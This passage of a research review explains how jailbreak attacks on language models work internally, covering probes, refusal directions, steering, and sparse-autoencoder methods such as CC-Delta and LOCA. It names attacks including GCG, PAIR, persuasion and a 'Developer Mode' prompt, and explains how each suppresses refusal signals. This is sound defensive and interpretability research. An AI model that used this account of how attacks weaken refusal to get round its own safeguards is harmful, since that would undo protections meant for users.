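Average accuracy is below 70% on every model except Ministral, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. The averages seem to include one result with no method held out, so the true figures are probably slightly lower. More complicated probes didn't fix the low accuracy, since the linear probe beat the MLP on three of the five models.

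These figures are weaker evidence for distinct features than they seem. Each held-out set appears to contain all 300 prompts from one method, so the share of successes depends on the method. On Llama 3.2 3B, no method succeeded more than 14% of the time, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The trained probes averaged only 55% to 64% accuracy. They must have predicted success far too often, which would be expected if their training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures.

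Such a probe might still score successful prompts higher than failed ones. In that case the feature would have carried over to the new method, and only the cutoff would be wrong. Researchers could check this by calculating how often a random successful prompt scores higher than a random failed one, which doesn't depend on the cutoff.

The probes may also have learned to recognize the methods themselves. If one method nearly always works and another almost never does, a probe can score well just by telling them apart, but this won't help with a method that wasn't in its training data. Testing the probes on successes and failures from a single familiar method would show how much they detect besides the method.

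Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models on 100 plain harmful requests. They shifted the activations towards what a probe associated with a failed or a successful jailbreak, and chose settings that kept MMLU scores close to normal. Without steering, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. Steering towards failure reduced this to 4.8% with the MLP probe and 15.2% with the linear probe. A short round of safety fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 11.8%. Steering towards success raised compliance to 41.0% with the MLP probe and 27.8% with the linear probe.

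The patterns the probes found can therefore affect whether a model complies. But the test used plain requests, so it doesn't show that any particular attack works by changing those patterns. The larger effect of the MLP probe also doesn't prove that the relevant features are non-linear, because the two methods adjust the activations differently, and the MLP method may have allowed a stronger adjustment before MMLU scores fell.

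### How both findings can hold

Ball and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts with plain ones, while Kirch and colleagues mainly compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. A shift that all jailbreak prompts cause, whether or not they succeed, would dominate the first comparison but would not help distinguish the two groups in the second.

Suppose the cinema chatbot's activations consist of only three numbers. The first rises for any disguised question, the second rises as the story gets more absorbing, and the third rises as the question is more thoroughly encoded. The chatbot gives away the ending when their sum exceeds 2.

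| Prompt | Any disguise | Story | Code | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuses |
| Weak story | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 | Refuses |
| Strong story | 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 2.4 | Complies |
| Weak code | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Refuses |
| Strong code | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | Complies |
| Strong code minus story vector | 0 | −1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Refuses |

The average story prompt gives the jailbreak vector $(1,1,0)$, and the average code prompt gives $(1,0,1)$. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.5. Subtracting the story vector from the strong code prompt makes the chatbot refuse, as in Ball and colleagues' experiment.

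Suppose someone trains a probe to tell strong stories from weak ones. Only the second number differs between them, so the probe relies on it. That number is 0 for every code prompt, so the probe predicts that they will all fail and misses the strong one. Its accuracy on the two code prompts is 50%, even though half of each jailbreak vector's squared length is shared.

The example shows only that the two findings are compatible. The studies also used different models, and steering is an easier test to pass because a large enough push can restore refusal without locating the exact boundary between success and failure. Running both analyses on the same models and prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from these differences.

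### A refusal signal that attacks suppress

Jailbreak prompts may share the effect of weakening the model's refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found a single direction that largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the models comply with far more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about yoga. The researchers named it the refusal direction for this effect, but caution that it could equally represent "harm" or "danger".

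They also examined how their optimized suffix lowered the signal. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful request, but they drew more on the suffix when it was present.

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) propose that attacks in general work by suppressing this signal, which they call the refusal feature. They tested GCG, PAIR, human-written templates and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. On all three models, successful attacks moved the activations away from refusal by much more than expected by chance. When the researchers reset the refusal feature to its average value for plain harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working.

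Yu and colleagues conclude that the attacks share one mechanism. The experiment suggests that the attacks worked only if the refusal signal stayed low, but it doesn't show what lowered the signal. Similarly, an engineer could stop both the usher story and the grandfather story from the opening example by installing a switch that made the cinema chatbot decline, but she would learn little about why either story had worked.

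Still, a shared final step could be enough for a useful defence. Yu and colleagues trained three models to refuse harmful requests while the refusal feature was suppressed, so that refusal would depend less on this one signal. They report that all three became much more robust to a wide range of attacks.

### Does the model still register the harm?

A model might comply with a jailbreak prompt because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it still does but the refusal signal fails. Zhao and colleagues separated these possibilities by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the instruction and prompts the model to reply.

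At the end of the instruction, the model represented harmful requests that it accepted much like harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the template, it represented them much like harmless requests that it accepted. The first position therefore seems to reflect mainly whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse. The two corresponding directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

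To test what the directions do, the researchers added a question after each request asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions are separate, because if harm and refusal were a single signal, both additions would have affected the answers in the same way.

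Zhao and colleagues then built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on prompts that had jailbroken the models. It classified 91% to 100% of the successful suffix attacks as harmful, but only 42% to 75% of the persuasion attacks. For template attacks, it did so for 100% on two Llama models and 54% on Qwen. Most of the suffix attacks seem to have left the harmfulness signal intact, while persuasion often seems to have weakened it. Templates may work differently in different models.

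Given these results, Ball and colleagues' harmfulness vector may partly track refusal, because they measured harmfulness mainly at an end-of-instruction tag, which belongs to the template. When they averaged over all the tokens instead, the drop in harmfulness was smaller in every model except MPT. Zhao and colleagues point out that jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless ones at the end of the template simply because the model is about to accept both. Some of the similarity between jailbreak vectors could likewise arise because the jailbreaks succeeded.

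### Similar models fail on the same attacks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models on 33 jailbreak strategies applied to 313 harmful requests. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in the model's activations. They measured the similarity of two models by how often they agreed on these neighbours. If jailbreaks only exploited gaps in each model's safety training, how similarly two models represent harmless text should matter little to whether a jailbreak transfers between them.

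Attacks that were strong on one model were more likely to work on another if the two models were similar. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Models from the same family also share much of their training, so this pattern could have other causes.

Angell and colleagues trained some models to imitate other models' answers to harmless prompts, while reinforcing their own refusals of harmful ones. The models' representations became more similar, and attacks transferred between them more often. This makes it more plausible that similar representations help attacks transfer, and suggests that jailbreak success depends partly on how a model represents text in general. But these representations are shared between models, and two attacks could both transfer well while exploiting different parts of them.

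### One mechanism or many

Even refusal may involve more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each set had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

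If different directions can have the same effect on output, two jailbreak vectors that both restore refusal may do so in different ways. Two attacks with different directions might also exploit the same weakness.

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on seven families of attack. The families occupied different regions, some of which overlapped with harmless prompts. The researchers caution that the plots alone can't show whether a shared safety direction exists. The plots show only three dimensions out of thousands, and prompts can sit in different places yet share a shift, as the story and code prompts do in the cinema example.

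Dang and colleagues built a defence that monitors how widely the model's attention is spread as it writes. When the spread stays unusually wide, the defence weakens or reverses one layer's changes to the activations. It doesn't use a fixed direction, yet on one model it stopped 97% of the attacks on average. A defence can evidently work without a shared direction, though one may still exist.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a mechanism. There is fairly good evidence that many attacks share a late step, in which the refusal signal drops and the model then complies. The evidence that this drop has a shared cause is much weaker, because suffixes and persuasion affected the harmfulness signal differently in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Most of these studies also average over many prompts of one type, which would hide differences within the type. Kumar and Ahuja avoid this by explaining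 one prompt at a time.

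## Sparse autoencoder features and tests of what they cause

A jailbreak vector combines everything a jailbreak changes into one direction, so it can't show which parts of the change matter. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the same activations into thousands of latents, and researchers can adjust a few and leave the rest alone. In one Llama model, six to eight such adjustments are enough on average to make the model refuse a jailbreak prompt it had answered. The latents involved rarely correspond to named tactics, but most studies weren't designed to look for tactics.

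### Latents that follow the topic of a request

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) looked for latents linked to jailbreaks in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They sampled 1,500 harmful requests from three public datasets, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the direct questions as disguised ones, and dropped the prompts that drew no harmful answer. They then trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on activations from the model's first attention layer.

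Most of the latents were almost never active, so the researchers examined the remaining 473. They used GPT-4.1 to classify each latent by the 100 tokens on which it was most active. It classified 339 as "junk" because they responded to punctuation, filler words or boilerplate. The other 134, which the researchers called "rich", responded to meaningful words. To find out what a rich latent was about, the researchers listed the categories of harm in the ten prompts that activated it most strongly.

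The category "Illegal and Dangerous Activities" appeared on the lists of 131 of the 134 rich latents. Hate speech appeared on 87 and privacy on 74, and every rich latent was linked to more than one category. Aswal and Hudelot attribute the figure of 131 to skewed data, since far more prompt labels fall under illegal activities than under any other category. If one prompt out of ten is enough to put a category on a latent's list, a category that covers 32% of the prompts would appear on about 131 of the 134 lists even if each latent's ten prompts were drawn at random. The figure is therefore weak evidence that these latents represent illegal activity.

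The study is also weak evidence that latents respond to a prompt's topic and not to its tactic. The prompts covered many topics, but their disguises were very similar because GPT-4.1 had rewritten them all in a similar way and they all opened by announcing a hypothetical scenario. The SAE learned a latent that responded to the word "here" in that opening, and the researchers classed it as junk. This was reasonable for a study of harm categories, and the latent may only have recognized a word. Someone looking for tactics would still want to know whether it responds to other ways of introducing a hypothetical scenario.

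The researchers also built a filter from the rich latents. Their best rule blocked a prompt if at least eight of the latents were strongly active on the same token. It caught 78.8% of 250 harmful prompts but also blocked 21.6% of 250 harmless ones. Llama Guard caught 39.2% and blocked no harmless prompts. The researchers seem to have tuned the filter on these same prompts, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. As with a probe, the filter's accuracy can't show whether any of the latents affect refusal.

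### How many safety latents an SAE contains

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, used pairs of texts to separate a topic from everything else in a query. For each query about a sensitive topic, a language model wrote a partner that left out the topic and kept the rest of the wording as similar as possible. The researchers then calculated how often each latent was active on the original but not on its partner:

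$$\text{freq}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_{ik}\,(1-q'_{ik})$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $q_{ik}$ is 1 if latent $k$ is active on the $i$th original query and 0 otherwise, and $q'_{ik}$ is defined the same way for that query's partner. A latent that responds to a common sentence structure will usually be active on both texts and score close to zero.

Weng and colleagues used this kind of comparison and automatic labelling to describe 1,758 safety-related latents in a small Qwen model. The latents cover pornography, politics, violence and terror. They also trained several SAEs on the same layer, changing only how many latents could be active at once.

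| Latents active at once | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE that reconstructed the activations most accurately contained no latents that passed the researchers' tests for a safety topic. The model was the same throughout, so the differences come from the SAEs. If researchers find no latent for a tactic such as role-play, the model may therefore still represent it, and an SAE with other settings might have a latent for it.

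The same kind of pairing could isolate a tactic, if the partner text kept the request and left out the disguise.

### The same request with and without its jailbreak

Assogba and colleagues do something close to this in a defence called CC-Delta, short for Context-Conditioned Delta Steering. They start with a harmful request and a wrapper attack that contains it word for word. They run both through the model, but compare the latents only on the tokens of the request itself. For pair $i$, the difference is

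$$\mathbf{d}^{(i)}=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t-\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\tilde{\mathbf{z}}^{(i)}_t$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the request, $\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t$ lists the latents on token $t$ of the plain request, and $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}^{(i)}_t$ lists them on the same token inside the jailbreak. A positive entry means that the jailbreak made the latent weaker.

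This partly solves the problem of length and template wording in Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors, because both averages cover the same words. But it misses the effect of instructions that a wrapper places after the request. In these models a token's activation depends only on the text up to that token, so later instructions can't change the activations that CC-Delta compares.

The next step is to choose which latents to steer. Suppose an engineer places ten questions about how films end inside the same story about an usher. One latent gets weaker on eight questions and doesn't change on the other two. Another changes on all ten, and a third gets stronger on five and weaker on five. CC-Delta drops latents that change in more than 95% of pairs, such as the second, because those changes probably reflect the template's format. It then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ignores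 pairs with no change and checks whether the other changes lean consistently in one direction. A latent with five changes each way would normally fail this test.

The latent that got weaker eight times out of eight would pass on its own, since the probability of this by chance is $1/2^8$, or about 0.4%. However, if each of the roughly 65,000 latents in the smallest SAE had eight random changes, around 250 would get weaker every time by luck. The researchers therefore apply a standard correction for multiple tests (Benjamini-Hochberg), which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. They rank the surviving latents by

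$$R_f=\frac{|\text{median}(d_f)|}{\text{std}(d_f)+\epsilon}$$

where $d_f$ is the set of differences for latent $f$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score favours latents that change by a similar amount in most pairs.

To defend the model, CC-Delta adds back to each top-ranked latent the average amount by which the jailbreaks reduced it. An operator chooses how many latents to adjust and how strongly. Once those choices are fixed, the procedure is equivalent to adding one vector to the activations. CC-Delta is therefore closely related to subtracting a jailbreak vector, and the SAE mainly serves to select which parts of the vector to keep.

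### What steering these latents achieved

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four models with 808 harmful requests, half of them for training. They used 12 fixed attacks and PAIR, which adapts to the target model's answers. Five of the fixed attacks, all wrappers, supplied the training pairs.

Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers, as rated by two automatic judges. For utility, they measured knowledge on MMLU, instruction following on the IFEval benchmark, and the fluency of the answers. The table gives safety on the 12 fixed attacks. For the two steering methods, the researchers chose the safest setting that lowered no utility measure by more than ten points. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) steers with a single average difference and no SAE. The self-reminder is a short instruction to behave responsibly, placed before the user's prompt. The last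 column gives the results when OpenAI's moderation tool screened the prompts.

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | CAA | Self-reminder | Moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta beat CAA on every model, though only barely on the larger Gemma. On Llama, CAA had no useful setting within the limit. However, the self-reminder did better than CC-Delta there and didn't reduce the model's ability to follow instructions, which CC-Delta lowered by nearly seven points. The moderation tool did better than CC-Delta on all four models, but the researchers didn't measure how many harmless prompts it would block.

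PAIR was much harder to stop. The next table shows safety under PAIR when the operator accepts a loss of up to 10 or 25 points on any utility measure.

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, up to 10 | CC-Delta, up to 25 | CAA, up to 25 | Moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 22.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 18.3 | 36.0 |
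| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 62.9 | 27.5 | 39.4 |

At the larger loss, CC-Delta clearly beat both alternatives on three of the four models. Its training pairs contained no rewritten requests, so the latents it found must matter for more than the five wrappers. The researchers conclude that these latents are tied to how jailbreaks work and don't just reflect surface formatting. The transfer to PAIR is good evidence for this, although strong steering can also raise safety by damaging the model. When the researchers did not limit the loss, safety passed 98% on every model, but fluency dropped to between 0 and 20 out of 100.

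Further tests on Llama suggest that the selection rule matters. Results got worse when the researchers compared whole prompts instead of matching tokens, and when they skipped the statistical filter. When they dropped both steps, safety was high but utility fell sharply. Token matching didn't help CAA, so it seems useful only with the SAE.

Good results generally required changing tens or hundreds of latents. The experiment therefore shows that changing the whole set affects compliance, but it can't show which latents were responsible or whether the same ones mattered for every attack.

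Assogba and colleagues also found that all 25 of the highest-ranked latents for Llama were weaker in the jailbreak context, and that 19 of them were never active there. This suggests that jailbreaks may work more by suppressing what the model computes about a plain request than by adding something new. Few of the latents' labels help explain why. The top latent's label mentions freedom of speech and assembly, but others mention musicians, healthy drinks and Java code, and none names a tactic. The text that activates the musician latent often refers to danger or harm, so its label may omit the relevant part.

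### From latents that precede refusal to single-prompt explanations

Other methods use the refusal direction to find relevant latents, and Kumar and Ahuja describe two of them. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) measured how strongly a later layer pointed in the refusal direction and used gradients to estimate which latents in an earlier layer would increase that signal. Steering with these latents made a model refuse three hand-picked prompts. Yeo and colleagues (2025) first selected latents whose directions resembled the refusal direction, then kept those that most affected the model's output when patched. Steering with these could cause refusal or bypass it.

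Both methods average their estimates over all the tokens in a prompt. If strengthening a latent encourages refusal at one token and discourages it at another, the two effects can cancel out. The methods also choose all their latents at once, although changing one latent may alter the effects of the others.

Kumar and Ahuja designed LOCA (short for "local, causal") to avoid both problems. Given a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, LOCA looks for a small set of changes to the jailbreak's activations that restores the refusal. Each change affects one latent's direction at one token.

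### How LOCA chooses each change

Once LOCA has matched the tokens of the two prompts, it compares the model's predictions for the first token of the reply. Let $\mathbf{p}_o$ be the probabilities after the original request and $\mathbf{p}_j$ the probabilities after the jailbreak. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$\text{KL}(\mathbf{p}_o\,\|\,\mathbf{p}_j)=\sum_{w}p_o(w)\log\frac{p_o(w)}{p_j(w)}$$

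The sum covers every token $w$ that could come first in the reply. The divergence is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical. It is large if the original request makes an opening such as "I" likely and the jailbreak makes that opening unlikely.

Testing every latent at every token would take far too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each possible change with a first-order approximation. For token $i$ and a latent with direction $\mathbf{v}$, the score is

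$$d(i,\mathbf{v})=\big[\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_{j,i}}\text{KL}(\mathbf{p}_o\,\|\,\mathbf{p}_j)^{\top}\mathbf{v}\big]\;\big[(\mathbf{h}_{o,m(i)}-\mathbf{h}_{j,i})^{\top}\mathbf{v}\big]$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{j,i}$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$ and $\mathbf{h}_{o,m(i)}$ is the activation at the matching token of the original request. The first bracket gives the slope, meaning how fast the divergence rises as the activation moves along $\mathbf{v}$. The second gives the distance that the activation would have to move to reach the original's value. Their product estimates how much the divergence would change, so LOCA picks the most negative score.

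It then replaces the jailbreak's value along that direction with the original's and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1, the new activation is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_{j,i}=\mathbf{h}_{j,i}-\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{j,i}+\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{o,m(i)}$$

After each change, LOCA runs the model again, recalculates all the scores and picks the next change.

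Suppose the cinema chatbot has given away an ending inside the usher story, and LOCA is comparing three possible changes:

| Change | Slope | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the "fiction" latent at "usher" | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Strengthen the "spoiler" latent at "scene" | −0.5 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Weaken the "workplace" latent at "colleague" | 0.1 | −5 | −0.5 |

LOCA weakens the fiction latent first. Without the story, the chatbot may already be treating the question as a request for a spoiler, so the slope for the spoiler latent might shrink to −0.1 and its score to −0.2. The workplace latent would then be the better second choice. A method that ranked the changes only once would still pick the spoiler latent second.

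### How few changes restore refusal

Kumar and Ahuja selected jailbreak attempts from Kirch and colleagues' collection where a model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. They allowed each method up to 20 changes in one layer, and counted a refusal when the model's most likely first token matched the one for the plain request.

| Model | Changes LOCA needed on average | Layer |
|---|---|---|
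| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 to 8 | Early layers |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 | 36 and later |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 10 |

The methods of Lee and Yeo generally failed to restore refusal after 20 changes. The comparison isn't entirely fair to them, because neither method was meant to find the smallest set of changes for one prompt, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both. LOCA also directly optimizes the prediction of the first token, which is what the refusal measure checks. But LOCA also did best in a more independent test, in which the HarmBench classifier judged the full answers for 50 Llama examples after 20 changes. Simplified versions of LOCA did worse on Gemma 2, which suggests that scoring each token separately and recalculating after each change both help.

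The first token can be a poor guide to the rest of an answer. In about 10% of the eligible Llama examples, the plain request and the jailbreak led to the same first word. Some jailbreaks, for instance, have the model begin with a refusal and then give a second, unrestricted answer. The divergence in these cases is small from the start, which gives LOCA little signal. Kumar and Ahuja point out that the problem is concentrated in a few attack methods, so researchers can predict where it will occur.

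CC-Delta needed tens or hundreds of latents to mitigate jailbreaks, while LOCA needed only a handful of changes. This difference is consistent with different prompts depending on different latents, because a defence against all the prompts would have to cover all those latents. But LOCA also picks the exact token and uses values from the matching plain request, so it would probably need fewer changes even if the prompts depended on the same latents.

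### What counts as an explanation

Making LOCA's changes restores refusal, so they pass the test for a cause set out at the start. However, LOCA searches many thousands of latents at every token for whatever pushes the model's reply towards a refusal, so it could find changes that restore refusal but have little to do with why the jailbreak worked.

LOCA did about as well when the researchers matched the tokens of the two requests at random. They find this counterintuitive and suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry similar safety information. If so, a change at a token may add a general sign of harm to the jailbreak rather than undo something specific that the jailbreak did there.

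Two further experiments would help. Researchers could copy the jailbreak's values for the chosen latents into the plain request. If the model then complied, the case that these latents explain the jailbreak would be much stronger. Researchers could also apply LOCA to a harmless prompt, using values from a refused request. If six changes were enough to make the model refuse the harmless prompt, needing only six on a jailbreak would be less impressive.

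In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's prompt. By the middle layers, it had shifted towards punctuation and the chat template that follows the prompt. Since Zhao and colleagues located the refusal signal at the end of the template, changes there may restore the signal without showing what lowered it. Changes in early layers are more likely to reveal the cause but have been harder to interpret.

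### One jailbreak explained at two layers

Kumar and Ahuja illustrate this with a prompt that asked Llama for help with an illegal purchase and told it to operate in a privileged "Developer Mode". LOCA restored refusal with two changes at layer 11. It first strengthened a latent that responds to harmful chat requests, at a template token just before the reply. It then weakened a latent that responds to requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt. The researchers interpret this to mean that the jailbreak suppressed a signal of harm and made the request seem like an innocent programming task.

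That explanation is plausible, and its second half connects a latent to a recognizable tactic. At layer 3, though, LOCA needed five changes to restore refusal, and most are hard to relate to the prompt. The latents it weakened respond to generic text, website newsletters and descriptions of chemical companies. The last change restored refusal by strengthening a latent associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misunderstood that latent.

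Both sets of changes work, so neither can be the only explanation. LOCA picks the best single change at each step, which doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) also explains a single jailbreak, by tracing internal features through Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model responds to a prompt that disguises its topic.

### Why explain one prompt at a time?

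Kumar and Ahuja argue that averages can hide the reason a particular jailbreak succeeded. In the opening example, cancelling the fiction shift made the cinema chatbot refuse the usher story but not the grandfather story. An engineer who averaged over many stories might wrongly conclude that fiction explains them all, or that fiction and kindness to children each partly explain every story.

The drawback is that a single explanation can't show what jailbreaks have in common. Researchers would have to explain many prompts and compare the results. For example, they could run LOCA on individual role-play prompts, some about violence and others about cyberattacks, and count how often the same latents appear. This would also test the suspicion that one tactic works for different reasons depending on the topic. Kumar and Ahuja report which kinds of token LOCA changed across many prompts, but not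 which latents recurred. Counting exact matches could make the explanations look more different than they are, because an SAE can spread one concept over several similar latents.

### The effect of an SAE's training data

An SAE is more likely to learn a latent for something that appears often in its training text. Kumar and Ahuja used Gemma SAEs that were trained on web pages, code and scientific articles, and Llama SAEs that were also trained on chat conversations and data about misaligned behaviour. They found the Llama latents much easier to interpret and attribute this to the chat data, though they describe it as an anecdotal impression.

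The other studies fit this pattern. Weng and colleagues trained on text about their four safety topics and found more than a thousand latents for those topics. The training prompts for the SAE in *LLMSymGuard* all began with the same phrase, and the SAE learned a latent for a word in that phrase.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because the studies also differ in model, layer and SAE size. A proper test would be to train two SAEs on the same layer of the same model, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same amount of text with jailbreak prompts mixed in. If only the second had latents for role-play or dictated openings, the difference would probably be due to the training data.

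### Comparing sets of prompts by their latents

SAEs can also describe a large collection of texts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind WildTeaming) feed each text to a "reader" model, in this case Llama 3.3 70B. They record which latents are active anywhere in the text and calculate how often each latent appears in each collection. For collections $A$ and $B$, the difference for latent $k$ is

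$$\Delta_k=\frac{\text{texts in }A\text{ with latent }k}{\text{texts in }A}-\frac{\text{texts in }B\text{ with latent }k}{\text{texts in }B}$$

The researchers relabel the 200 latents with the largest differences, and a language model turns the labels into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then checks each hypothesis against every text. When the researchers compared the answers of different chatbots this way, the differences they found were larger on average than those proposed by a language model that read the answers directly. The direct approach also used two to eight times as many tokens. Much of the saving in tokens comes from the reader model processing each text only once, no matter how many comparisons follow.

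Nobody appears to have published this kind of comparison for jailbreak prompts, but it would be fairly easy to do. Researchers could start with Bravansky and colleagues' WildJailbreak prompts and compare the 536 that Llama 3.1 8B didn't refuse with the 4,464 it refused.

With so many latents, some would differ by chance. If every latent were active in half the prompts and none was related to success, the largest gap among about 60,000 of them would still be around ten percentage points. Researchers would need to confirm any finding on prompts they had set aside.

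Comparing jailbreaks with plain requests would be less informative because jailbreaks tend to be longer. If a latent were active by accident on one token in a thousand, and one such token were enough for a text to count, the latent would appear in about 2% of 20-token requests but 33% of 400-token jailbreaks.

The available SAE may also lack some of the most relevant latents. It has 65,536 latents, but Jiang and colleagues found existing labels for only 61,521. Goodfire, the company that supplied the SAE, had removed many harmful features, which the researchers say may explain the difference. If so, the missing latents would mostly concern dangerous topics, and latents for tactics such as role-play might still be there. Goodfire trained the SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the two chat logs from which WildTeaming mined its tactics, so the training text contained jailbreaks.

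A difference in frequency is only a correlation, and the reader model isn't the model under attack. Jiang and colleagues show how to test such a correlation in a case unrelated to safety. They noticed that certain mathematics problems in a training dataset tended to come with answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". They wrote new prompts with and without the suspected triggers and confirmed that a model trained on the data had learned the same pattern. Researchers could do the same for jailbreaks by adding a suspected feature to some prompts and leaving it out of others.

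### Do the latents match named tactics?

So far, there are only scattered matches between latents and jailbreak tactics. The coding latent in the "Developer Mode" example is related to that prompt's tactic, although the tactic isn't defined by writing code. Jiang and colleagues mention a latent labelled "Roleplay scenarios", which shares its name with one of the most common tactics, but they found it in ordinary chat prompts and didn't test it on jailbreaks. The latents in *Safe-SAIL* represent topics because the researchers looked for topics.

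A direct test could adapt Weng and colleagues' method for selecting candidates. Suppose researchers write 100 role-play jailbreaks and pair each with the same request without the role-play. If a latent is active on 80 of the jailbreaks and 10 of the plain requests, its recall is $80/100 = 0.80$ and its precision is $80/(80+10) \approx 0.89$, so it matches role-play well. The researchers could then remove the latent's contribution on the jailbreaks and count how many the model still answers.

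The two halves of this test could easily give different results. A latent might identify role-play almost perfectly but have no effect on refusal, if the model detected the role-play but complied for another reason. CC-Delta's results suggest the opposite is also possible, since adjusting its latents reduced harmful answers even though their labels match no known tactic.

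## What reading examples can and cannot establish

Whether researchers start from prompts or from activations, someone has to read examples to name what they found. Reading is a good way to come up with a name and catch obvious mistakes, but it doesn't reliably show what the sample left out or whether the name also fits texts nobody has read.

### Rare tactics in a small sample

If a tactic appears in a share $p$ of all prompts, the chance that a random sample of $n$ prompts contains no example of it is

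$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n$$

The WildTeaming researchers read about 200 prompts by hand. A random sample of 200 would have a $0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$ chance of missing a tactic present in 0.5% of prompts, even though about 84 of the roughly 16,850 prompts in their collection would use it.

| Share of prompts with the tactic | Chance of missing it in 200 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
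|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.01% | 59 |
| 1% | 13% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2,995 |

A reader who sees a tactic only once may dismiss it as an oddity, and a tactic used in 0.5% of prompts has only about a 26% chance of appearing at least twice in a sample of 200. If a collection contained 50 tactics this rare, the sample would miss about 18 of them on average. These figures assume the reader recognizes every example.

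A tactic used in 1.5% of a collection's prompts has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 200. Someone who reads 200 random prompts and finds no ciphers can therefore be fairly confident that ciphers are uncommon in that collection.

### Two minutes per latent

Reading examples for all 65,536 latents in a single SAE would take about 2,200 hours at two minutes per latent, or roughly a year of full-time work. Two minutes is realistic. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed three experts using software built for this task. The experts took between 0.75 and 0.93 minutes on average to decide whether a latent's label was adequate, and between 0.83 and 1.08 minutes to decide what was wrong if it wasn't. A latent that needed both decisions would therefore take between 1.6 and 2 minutes.

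An SAE usually covers one layer of a model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used a public set with one SAE for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE has about 32,000 latents, so reading examples for every latent in the set would take one person about 17 years. Measuring agreement would require a second reader, which would double the work.

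Researchers therefore read examples for a random sample of latents or only for those that rank highest on some measure, or they have a language model write the labels. Each of these shortcuts can mislead them.

### Reading the strongest examples

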